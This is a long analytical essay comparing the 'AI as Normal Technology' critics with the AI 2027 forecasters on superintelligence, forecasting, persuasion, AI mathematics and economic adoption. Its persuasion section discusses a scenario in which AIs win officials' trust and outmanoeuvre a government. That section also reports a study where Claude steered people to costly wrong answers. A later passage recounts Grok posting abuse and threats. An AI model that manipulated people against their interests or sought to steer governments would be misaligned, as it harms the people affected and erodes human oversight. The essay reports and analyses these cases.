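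The critics' Knight First Amendment Institute essay bases this verdict on three claims. One is that intelligence is not well defined across species, let alone measurable on a single scale. The critics therefore object to popular drawings of an intelligence explosion, which put animals, people and AI along one line.

The critics also argue that AI's effects depend on power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and technology. In that sense, the critics write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

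The remaining claim is that people already perform close to the best possible level in many real-world tasks. Evidence could refute this claim, and the scenario depends on it being false. Someone could stop using the word "intelligence" and still expect AI to far outperform people at designing weapons or running companies.

### A jumbo jet and a person on a train

In the AI Futures Project essay, Alexander answers the objection that intelligence has no single scale with a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either. A snake can be forty feet long and six inches wide, a hot-air balloon is huge but floats, and a person standing on a train is arguably larger than the train, yet everyone knows that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Alexander thinks intelligence works the same way.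 Nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored that difference would make bad predictions about both.

The jet is easy to compare with a person because it is longer, heavier and bulkier. People need a common scale only when each of two things leads on some measure. Kokotajlo's definition in the Bankless debate avoids that need by requiring the AI to beat the best humans at every important cognitive task, so nobody has to decide how much skill at chess makes up for a lack of skill at diplomacy.

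This makes the idea of superintelligence coherent but demanding. An AI that led in ninety-nine important tasks but fell behind in one would not qualify. Today's models are uneven, since they can prove famous theorems but may invent a phone number when filling out a form.

Kokotajlo's definition is also weaker than the last milestone in AI 2027, an AI that is *much* better than the best human at everything and makes research 2,000 times faster. A critic could therefore accept that superintelligence as he defines it is possible and still reject the final steps of the scenario.

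### Counting tools as human ability

The critics seriously hold a view similar to the parody's joke about the person on the train. They count tools as part of human ability, because what people can do has always depended on their tools. Comparing AI with a person who has no AI would be like testing an accountant without a spreadsheet. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

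This is hard to refute because it is nearly true by definition. Anyone who can give a task to an AI and pass on its answer will do about as well as the AI. The critics concede that a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it, and they don't deny that AI has far surpassed people at chess. So the important question is whether the person adds anything. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 problems right. A colleague who can find and fix half of its mistakes raises the total to 95, but one who can't tell which answers are wrong leaves it at 90.

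The comparison also assumes that the AI remains a tool. Narayanan said on Bankless that if people keep control of AI, improvements in AI will in effect be improvements in human intelligence. Kokotajlo replied that acting autonomously in the world is one of the tasks a superintelligence would do better than people. Whether anyone would let it act autonomously is a separate dispute.

### Chess and writing

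Narayanan accepts that AI will be superhuman at some things, as it has been at chess for twenty years. Human chess players are limited by how much they can calculate, so a faster calculator beats them. He thinks most tasks are more like writing, where extra calculation helps much less. This is partly because people disagree about what good writing is. Writers can also only draw on what they know about the world, and some knowledge requires slow experiments. Finally, a text can only do so much to persuade its reader. A million copies of an AI running at fifty times human speed would face the same limits.

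In their essay, the critics add that few real tasks require superhuman speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the whole system.

Only the limit on persuading the reader is a true ceiling. Disagreement about quality makes it hard to measure who writes better, but readers might still come to prefer an AI's books. Limited knowledge holds back each writer far more than it holds back humanity as a whole. Nobody has read all of law, medicine and history, and an AI that had read it all could write better about a medical lawsuit without discovering anything new. Speed can also improve quality if the AI is a good enough judge to pick the best of a thousand drafts.

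Kokotajlo did not dispute that such ceilings exist. He said that if the best possible writing is only slightly better than the best human writing, a superintelligence will be only slightly better at writing. Narayanan then asked what would cause the dramatic acceleration if AI is only a little better than humans, since nobody would expect economic output to grow tenfold because people had got a little better at something.

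For AI research, Kokotajlo pointed to the forecasters' 25-fold speed-up, which comes mostly from running many fast copies of the AI and much less from better judgement. He had no similar calculation for the rest of the economy, so he started from how long America took to convert its factories in the Second World War and compared the best modern manufacturers with ordinary ones. He thought SpaceX made progress about five times faster than Boeing. He suggested that many superintelligences working together might beat the best human managers by a similar factor, so a similar conversion might take a third or a fifth as long.

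So a small lead in skill can have large effects if the AI is also fast, cheap and easy to copy. These advantages help most with tasks that can be shared among many workers or that benefit from repeated attempts, such as writing software. They help little with a single speech to a sceptical audience. Narayanan's own example was a surgeon who operates much faster than a colleague but barely increases the number of patients the hospital can treat.

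### How far above the best person the limit lies

Kokotajlo also gave a reason to expect more than a small lead. In many fields, most professionals perform about equally well, a few work twice as fast, and the very best work four times as fast. If performance is heavy-tailed in this way, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, it would be a strange coincidence for the limit of possible performance to be just above the best human so far. Top performers bunched closely together would suggest a nearby limit.

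Alexander makes the same argument with populations. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will lose to the most skilled in a city of a million, who will lose to the most skilled in the world. How much the record rises with population depends on the distribution of skill. On an ordinary bell curve, the best of 100 people is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of a million 4.9, and the best of eight billion 6.4, so the record rises more and more slowly. In a heavy-tailed distribution where doubling the record takes eight times as many people, the best performance in the city is about 22 times the best in the village. In both cases, the record reflects how many people have been born so far and is weak evidence of what is possible.

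The argument works against anyone who assumes the human record is the limit. But the evidence for heavy tails comes mostly from output, such as papers published or rockets launched, where success brings money and talented colleagues, which lead to more success. SpaceX and Boeing differ in much more than the skill of their best engineer. Where performance means accuracy, the score has a fixed best value, so the best performers can't pull ahead indefinitely.

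Narayanan also noticed a tension in Kokotajlo's position, which allowed that AI might be only slightly better than people at many tasks yet relied on a long tail to put it far ahead. Kokotajlo answered that the length of the tail depends on the field. He thought the best researchers were orders of magnitude more productive than typical ones, whereas the best plumber might be only twice as fast. That is a sensible answer, and it means the scenario needs long tails in research and engineering but not in writing or plumbing.

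### Irreducible error

For tasks such as forecasting, the critics attribute the limit on human performance to "irreducible error", the error that remains even for a perfect forecaster because the events themselves are partly random. Suppose that, given everything anyone can find out, the favourite in each of many elections has a 70% chance of winning. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster would say 70% every time and average 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. One who says 60% would average 0.22, and one who says 50% would average 0.25.

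Without new information, no amount of computing power can bring the average below 0.21, and a perfect AI would beat the person who says 60% by only 0.01. But if a better poll shows that half the favourites have a 90% chance and the other half 50%, the best possible average falls to 0.17.

Even near the limit of accuracy, a tiny advantage in score can be worth a lot in practice. If a prediction market charges 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar when the favourite wins, someone who knows the true chance is 70% will earn about 17% per bet on average.

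Alexander accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should fall exactly at current human performance, and the history of forecasting suggests that it doesn't. A critic in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were as accurate as forecasters could get. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", ordinary people with unusually good records, and later teams and better methods of combining forecasts improved on them. Alexander adds that human evolution on the African savanna did not select for the best possible Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy.

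The critics objected in their guide that this last argument attacks a position their essay had rejected, in a section called "Human Ability Is Not Constrained by Biology". They asked whether Alexander thought they were claiming that a time-travelling savanna-dweller could predict elections. They also said that irreducible error can shrink over time as polls and training improve, and that AI may help improve both.

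They are right about the savanna, but Alexander's history of forecasting does address their view, because it is about tools and methods. They answer that forecasting requires fairly simple calculations, so a trained team with good data and simple tools can extract nearly everything the data contain, leaving little for an AI with the same data to find. Tournaments can test this disagreement, as long as the human forecasters do not simply copy the AI's answers.

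### Bots against professional forecasters

The critics predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams of humans using simple automated tools. In July 2026, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that he had thought about this prediction the longest without finding a decisive refutation. He called it a great test case. If AI stops improving once it matches the best humans, the critics may also be right about persuasion and research, at least in the near term. If it keeps improving, people should expect the same in other skills. He expected a decisive answer within two years.

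The forecasting website Metaculus runs the closest match to the critics' comparison. It gives a team of ten professional forecasters some of the same questions as its AI bots, and compares their forecasts with those of a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. The table combines Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* with the latest figures from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Negative scores mean the professionals did better. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

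| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6.0, judging by the reported p-value of 0.935 |

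The prediction has held so far, since the bots have never won a season. But in about a year they went from clearly worse than the professionals to level with them, as they also would if AI were about to overtake people. The change between the two latest seasons is far too small to show whether the bots are still catching up or have reached a limit.

The human forecasters are at least as strong a comparison group as the critics required. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports that the professionals use language models too. In one experiment with 991 people, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasters' accuracy by 24% to 28%. So the bots now match trained people who can use AI, which is more impressive than matching people with simple tools.

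The professionals still do better in individual rankings. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Adding more bots did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, because a larger team includes weaker bots, and perhaps also because bots make the same mistakes. Dan Schwarz, who runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, described one such case in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026). His system made 33 related forecasts about an export ban on Claude Fable, and nearly all of them rested on the wrong assumption that Americans would get access first.

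The Metaculus Cup is a looser match for the critics' prediction, which is mainly about teams, because people and bots compete in it individually. Luck also matters a great deal, since the Cup has only about fifty questions. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. A year earlier de Neufville had thought language models could not compete with the best people, but he now works with Preseen.

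ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters, produced the most widely reported result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that in March the superforecasters had led the nearest AI on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8, where 100 is perfect foresight.

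This comparison fits the critics' prediction less well. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, has a commercial interest, but its *Not So Fast* rightly objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Many of the benchmark's other questions are about economic and similar data series, where looking up past figures gives computers an advantage.

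*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, analyzes the same benchmark's market questions, on which forecasters can see the market's current price. It found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested did worse than that price, and that none reliably beat it after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. In Kokotajlo's terms, the best forecasters are bunched together, which suggests a nearby limit set by irreducible error. But a test that corrects for 527 comparisons can easily miss a small advantage, and scores can also bunch around the price because many forecasters copy it.

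Traders may have found such an advantage elsewhere. The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander thought this was partly because AI can check hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, while a person might need hours for each. The critics consider human slowness irrelevant to most tasks, but it limits how much money a person can make across many markets, even if it may not affect accuracy on a single question.

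Ordinary forecasting questions also don't cover what would happen if somebody took a certain action, which is what a strategist most needs to know. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote in November that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions, but the experts he consulted thought it was still worse than top superforecasters at these conditional questions. An AI planning to outmanoeuvre a government would depend on conditional forecasts, so tournament results may make AI look closer than it is to the skill the scenario requires.

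Top forecasters are plainly not near the limit of accuracy when they predict AI progress. They have underestimated it every year, and in the summer of 2026 both human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, that year. AI specialists have done better than superforecasters on such questions, so better forecasts were possible for people who knew the field.

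### Persuading people against their interests

The critics made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They stress this condition because people in most tests of persuasion have little or nothing to lose by being persuaded. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* measured whether people believed a claim after talking to an AI, and whether they would give a £20 bonus to charity. People lose nothing by changing their minds, and many like giving to charity, so the results are weak evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

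The same objection applies to Salvi and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), because participants lost nothing by agreeing with GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given some personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the online debates that had a clear winner.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) is a closer test. People took a quiz that paid for correct answers while a persuader tried to steer them towards right or wrong ones. The persuader was either a person who earned a bonus for success or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude succeeded more often in both directions, and the people it steered towards wrong answers earned less.

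This counts somewhat against the critics, because the quiz-takers acted against their financial interest. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants, not trained negotiators or con artists. The quiz-takers also stood to lose only small sums and did not know they were being asked to harm themselves. Persuading someone that a wrong answer is right is much easier than persuading them to hand over their savings. No ethical experiment could go that far, so the most important form of the prediction may stay untested.

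The critics' claim about persuading people to act against their own interests also doesn't cover what happens in AI 2027, where the AIs only have to convince officials that trusting them is the best way to keep up with China. The officials are already inclined to believe this. An AI no better than a skilled lobbyist might convince them, particularly if it could talk to every official at once and never lost patience. The critics say it is unclear how much allowance to make for people's limited patience and call this a minor limitation, but it may not be minor in a campaign that lasts months.

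### The proofs of 2026

AI has surpassed experts most clearly in mathematics, though tests on research problems gave mixed results as recently as June. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. Mathematicians had already solved all ten, so even a perfect score would not have shown that AI could do something they could not.

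Work with AI on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades is better evidence. By July, someone using the AI model Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Problem about how prime numbers are distributed, in November.

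Mathematics is like chess in that fixed rules decide whether a proof is correct, and finding one requires no experiments or agreement about taste. Other parts of the work, such as choosing a problem worth solving and explaining the solution well, are closer to writing. In First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), an October test of five AI systems on ten unpublished problems, about thirty expert referees gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and crediting earlier work.

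But the AI did not get these results just by calculating faster, the way a chess program wins games. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the Jacobian counterexample was quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said its proof uses a completely new construction. Inventing such constructions is what people usually mean by mathematical creativity.

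Mathematics is a problem for the critics under either definition of "computational" tasks. If these include having new ideas whenever a computer can check the result, then mathematics is like chess, but so is much of science and engineering, and AI will far surpass people at more than the "relatively few" tasks the critics expected. If they include only fast calculation, then mathematics is a counterexample. The contrast with writing is still useful, but the critics can predict little from it unless they say in advance which tasks are computational and which are like writing. They did so for forecasting and persuasion, which is why those two predictions are valuable.

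Their point about tools holds up better, at least for the Riemann hypothesis, where a person and an AI worked together. A separate proof of the *generalized* Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original as a special case, appeared the same day, and its authors had not used AI. So AI has not yet outclassed unaided experts in mathematics as it has in chess.

In other cases, humans are contributing less. Also in November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the result. Their work is still useful, because other people have to understand a proof before they can build on it. But it is closer to editing than to solving the problem, and the team would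 have had no result without the AI.

None of this shows that AI will be far better than people at politics or business, where ideas are harder to check. But the scenario depends on AI excelling first at AI research, where ideas are easier to test than in politics, though harder than in mathematics.

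## How fast AI would spread through the economy

An AI changes little until people use it, however capable it is. In the Bankless debate, Kokotajlo said AI was spreading slowly so far, about as fast as he had predicted. Both sides expected daily life in 2027 to look much as it did in 2025, so their disagreement begins with 2028. In the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence then begins to remake the economy, taking about a year instead of decades.

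### Where the one-year estimate comes from

Kokotajlo started from America's conversion of its factories in the Second World War, when car factories switched to building aircraft and the government cleared obstacles. That conversion gives a rough idea of how long capable people need to transform an industrial economy when the country treats the job as urgent. From his comparison of SpaceX with Boeing, he guessed that superintelligences would need only a third or a fifth as long.

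He did not say how long the wartime conversion took, but America was at war for a little under four years. A third of that is about fifteen months and a fifth is about nine, so his estimate of a year follows from his assumptions.

Another weakness of the wartime comparison is that people still ran the converted factories. A fully automated economy would need robots to do physical jobs. AI 2027 has America and China together making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Suppose that 50 million Americans do mainly physical work and one robot working day and night can replace four of them. America would then need 12.5 million robots, more than a year's production even if China got none. So even if the robot factories appeared on schedule, the physical economy would not be fully automated until around the start of 2030.

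The robots also have to be good enough. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil predicted that within a year AI would control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. This is a fairly bullish forecast from the more sceptical of the two debaters. If he is right, there would still be only about a year for robots to progress from folding laundry to running a car plant.

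Narayanan also applied his bottleneck argument to the whole economy, where he expected the least productive sector to determine the pace of growth. This is Amdahl's law applied to the economy, so the limit on growth depends on how large the slow sector is. If people buy everything in fixed proportions, total output can at most double when half of all work stays at its old speed, but it can grow tenfold when only a tenth does. Tenfold growth would not fit the critics' view of AI as a normal technology. Their argument therefore requires the slow part of the economy to be large, and to stay large even though companies have a strong incentive to shrink it.

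Kokotajlo answered that his method already allows for bottlenecks, because he compared whole transformations rather than their separate steps. SpaceX and the wartime planners also had to buy equipment, install it and find out why the assembly line didn't work. Sometimes they could avoid a bottleneck by doing things another way.

This is a reasonable way to make a rough estimate, but it becomes less reliable as the new case differs more from the old ones. A delay that hardly matters at human speed can matter a lot at five times that speed. A month for concrete to harden is about 3% of a three-year factory project but 14% of a seven-month one. Kokotajlo's factor of three to five also comes from a single pair of companies, so the true figure could easily be two, or differ widely between industries.

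### Why the critics expect decades

Deploying an AI capability means making it available, which may take a day for a chatbot. Diffusion is the slower process in which people and organizations change how they work to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that people who call AI adoption uniquely fast are usually thinking of deployment.

The critics accept that AI seems to be spreading fast, and they explain this by comparing it with the internet. People who started using the internet in the 1990s often had to wait for computers to become affordable. Meanwhile they tried it at work or at a friend's house, so they had some practice by the time they paid for a connection. AI companies release each new capability to everyone at once, so people have to keep deciding whether to use it, and the critics think they mostly decide not to. In the critics' view, instant access has probably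 made AI spread only slightly faster, though the spread feels much faster.

Safety is one reason to expect slow diffusion. In earlier work, Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or whether a child is at risk of abuse. Most used decades-old statistical methods, typically a simple formula with a few hand-picked facts. None used transformers, the design behind today's language models. The critics think this is largely because complicated models can fail in ways testers do not foresee.

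The main example in "AI as Normal Technology" is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, found the tool accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records, a prescription strongly suggests that the patient had sepsis, because doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics. For a new patient, the prescription comes only after a doctor has recognized the problem, when a warning is no longer much use.

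The example supports the critics' advice better than it supports their prediction. It shows why a careful hospital should test AI slowly, but it also shows a high-stakes field adopting a product too quickly, since hospitals had evidently started using this tool before anyone noticed the flaw.

Another reason is that organizations have to change before they benefit much from a new technology. Edison's first central power station opened in 1882, and the economic historian Paul David found that electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years afterwards. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rearranged the whole building around a production line. They also had to give workers more autonomy and change how they hired and trained them, and each industry had to experiment to find what worked.

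Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about the internet. Most office work now depends on it, which would have sounded crazy at the beginning, but the change took a few decades and they think its effect on productivity was small. They also mention radiology, a field in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training because AI would do better than radiologists within five years. The profession is now projected to grow for decades. The critics know of no particular skill that explains this, but they suspect that a job is more than its tasks.

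The critics add in their guide that AI often speeds up tasks that were not bottlenecks, because earlier software had already made them fast. In competitive fields, even a real productivity gain may benefit nobody. If the lawyers on both sides of a case can write twice as many motions, the judge has twice as much to read and the client gets no better justice.

The history of earlier technologies is a good reason to doubt that office workers with chatbots will transform the economy by themselves, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence. Unlike an electric motor, the AI in the scenario could work out a better factory layout and train the staff. The forecasters expect AI to help with its own diffusion, which no earlier technology could do to the same extent.

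### Bold adopters

In the AI Futures Project essay, Alexander argued that the critics had studied the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. Shortly before he wrote it, the social network X had released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and spent hours posting abuse, including graphic threats against X's chief executive. X took it down briefly, and after it returned, millions of people kept asking it to check facts. This is hard to reconcile with the view that fear of small errors will delay adoption for decades.

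Alexander also argued that individuals can bypass their institutions. To use a sepsis predictor, a hospital has to hold meetings, pay the developer, connect the tool to its records and train the staff, but a doctor can just type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether anything is missing. Alexander, himself a doctor, wrote that he and a growing number of his colleagues do this. He cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He concluded that AI had overtaken the old prediction tools, and that it is similar enough to a human assistant for a lawyer to consult it much as they would a paralegal.

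He seems right that this kind of use can spread without anyone's permission, but there is a limit to what one person can do alone. A doctor who gets a second opinion from a chatbot still cannot decide to let it prescribe drugs or to run the ward with half the nurses. Electricity raised productivity only after owners had reorganized their factories, and private use of a chatbot does not reorganize a workplace.

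The forecasters also reply that their scenario needs fast adoption mainly by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies already use their own models heavily. For government, Alexander cited a survey in which 51% of public employees used AI daily or several times a week. He also mentioned reports that AI had plausibly helped set President Trump's tariffs in April 2025. The tariff formula made little economic sense, but four popular chatbots suggested it when people asked how to design a tariff policy. The government denied using AI for this. The Defense Department had also just signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which the forecasters had not expected until late 2026.

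This argument is strong for the AI companies but weaker for the other two groups. A military contract doesn't show that officers rely on the product. An official who asks a chatbot for a formula has not given it any authority, although the tariff story, if true, shows that one careless question can have large effects.

Three groups cannot remake an economy on their own, because mines, power companies and thousands of suppliers also have to change. Alexander acknowledged that industry has more barriers to adoption, especially where it needs robots and rebuilt factories, but he expected AI to help overcome them by doing engineering and paperwork. The scenario's prediction about a few powerful institutions could therefore prove right even if its prediction about the wider economy proves wrong. Those institutions might come to depend on AI within a year while most businesses carried on much as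 before. The critics would then be right about the economy, but the situation could still be dangerous if the institutions were armies.

### Two readings of the same figures

Both sides cite a survey reported in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). It estimated that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers had reached only 20% three years after the first mass-market model. But most people used AI so rarely that it helped with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

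Narayanan and Kapoor think hours of use matter more than the number of users. A chatbot costs little or nothing to try, whereas a family that had paid for a computer was likely to use it a lot. They write that AI may well have spread more slowly than the computer did when measured by hours of use. Alexander replied that time is a poor measure of importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in a single session. He also expected hours of use to rise quickly.

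The critics and the forecasters are talking about different effects. Hours of use are a good guide to how much AI adds to the country's output, because an assistant that people hardly use cannot save them much work. The critics' figures imply that AI raised labour productivity by 0.1% to 0.9%, a quarter of the share of work hours it helped with. Hours are much less useful for judging whether AI has influenced an important decision.

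The two sides cite very different figures for doctors' use of AI. Alexander cites 76%, while the critics cite surveys by the American Medical Association. In those surveys, a majority of doctors said they used AI, but this included having it write up dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two sides' surveys probably asked different doctors different questions. Neither the 76% nor the 12% measures how often doctors changed a treatment because of what a chatbot wrote, which would matter most to patients.

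The critics report that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose a reasoning model on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI had released the first one, even though these models were far better at hard problems. They also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically, so a single change to the product removed much of the delay. The forecasters could fairly ask how many other delays would disappear the same way. The critics would presumably answer that picking a model from a menu is much easier to automate than reorganizing a hospital.

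Their guide also criticizes a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, far faster than earlier services. Several of those services grew slowly for good reasons. Facebook and Instagram were not much use until a person's friends had joined, Spotify began by invitation only, and Netflix charged a subscription for a small catalogue. The game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads grew about as fast as ChatGPT, and Threads proved somewhat disappointing. ChatGPT apparently took about a year to gain its next 100 million users. The critics are right that two months of people trying ChatGPT out of curiosity is almost no evidence of how people will work. But Alexander's case never depended on the chart, so discrediting it does little to weaken his argument.

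### Adoption up to late 2026

Bick and his colleagues have repeated their survey about every quarter, so we can now check Alexander's prediction that use would deepen. The table combines their results from the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. All figures are for Americans aged 18 to 64.

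| Measure | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% | 60.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33% | 45% | 40.5% |
| Working hours with help from AI | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Working hours saved by AI | 1.6% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

The latest figure of 5.3% isn't directly comparable with the old range of 0.5% to 3.5%, so the difference doesn't show that use has soared. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, the newer series is the midpoint between a low and a high estimate, because people report their use in broad brackets such as one to four hours a day. The midpoint of the old range was 2%, yet the newer series already stood at about 4% in late 2024, so the researchers must have changed more than how they present the result.

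In the consistent series, the share of working hours in which AI helps rose by about half in under two years, then fell in August. The fall may be due to summer holidays or chance, and one quarter is too little data to establish a reversal. If the growth up to the spring continued at the same percentage rate, AI would help with half of all working hours in roughly eight years. At the same number of percentage points a year, it would take more than thirty. The first estimate is shorter than the critics' "decades" and the second fits it well, but both are much longer than a year.

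The St. Louis Fed's economists call adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. The share ranges from 5% of animal caretakers to 87% of computer scientists. But of about 2,000 separate tasks the economists looked at, fewer than 3% are tasks where most of the people doing them use AI.

Some of the exceptions fit the critics' view. Based on their tasks, 61% of medical secretaries would be expected to use AI, but only 17% do. The economists suggest that privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes hold people back in jobs like this. But about half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, roughly twice as many as predicted, which fits Alexander's view that people find their own uses for it. Workers with at least six months' experience of AI also use it for more tasks, which suggests a learning curve that would slow adoption at first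 and deepen it later.

*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared America with Europe and found that AI adoption is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI use. This supports the critics' emphasis on organizations, although the link doesn't prove that better management increases AI use.

Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* found that a fifth of those surveyed had given AI a task that used to go to a colleague or contractor. AI still rarely did most or all of a task, but when it did, workers reported saving time in 53% of cases, compared with 37% when it only helped.

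### Counting firms

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on who is asked, so both sides could cite survey figures that support their view. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau, and that about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, and 69% said their firm used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a forty-hour week.

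The Census Bureau's survey is useful mainly for showing the direction of AI adoption. It asks whether a business used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The bureau then widened the question from producing goods and services to any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. Under the new wording, it rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

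AI use in health care rose from 18.1% to 27.6% over the same period, faster than the average. This fits poorly with the expectation that safety would hold back the whole sector, but a clinic that uses AI to schedule appointments counts the same as one that uses it to choose treatments. Large firms are well ahead of small ones. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the bureau's data, in which the share using AI is 41% for firms with at least 250 employees and between 21% and 34% for smaller ones.

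Willison also noticed that the question changed again on 19 October 2026. Because of an executive order, the bureau now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains that people used to call it AI. The new term does not refer to superintelligence in the forecasters' sense, but it may confuse some respondents, so any jump in the figures after that date deserves suspicion.

### Productivity, jobs and revenue

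American productivity, or output per hour of work, has been growing well. The government first estimated that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), then raised the estimate to 4.9% on 8 December (Mutikani, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, 2026). Single quarters are volatile, so growth over a whole year is a better guide. It was 2.1% in the first estimate (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*) and 2.4% after the revision.

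AI can explain only a small part of this. The share of working hours it saves rose by about 0.6 percentage points in seven quarters. Even if workers had turned all the saved time into extra output, that would have added about 0.3 points a year to productivity growth. The revision to the annual figure was just as large, so ordinary errors in official statistics could easily hide an effect of this size. The time savings are also self-reported, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

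Federal Reserve Board staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They judged that AI's effects on productivity had been small so far and that the recent pickup probably had causes that predated the spread of generative AI. They found a much clearer effect on investment, with companies spending heavily on data centres and driving up the price of memory chips.

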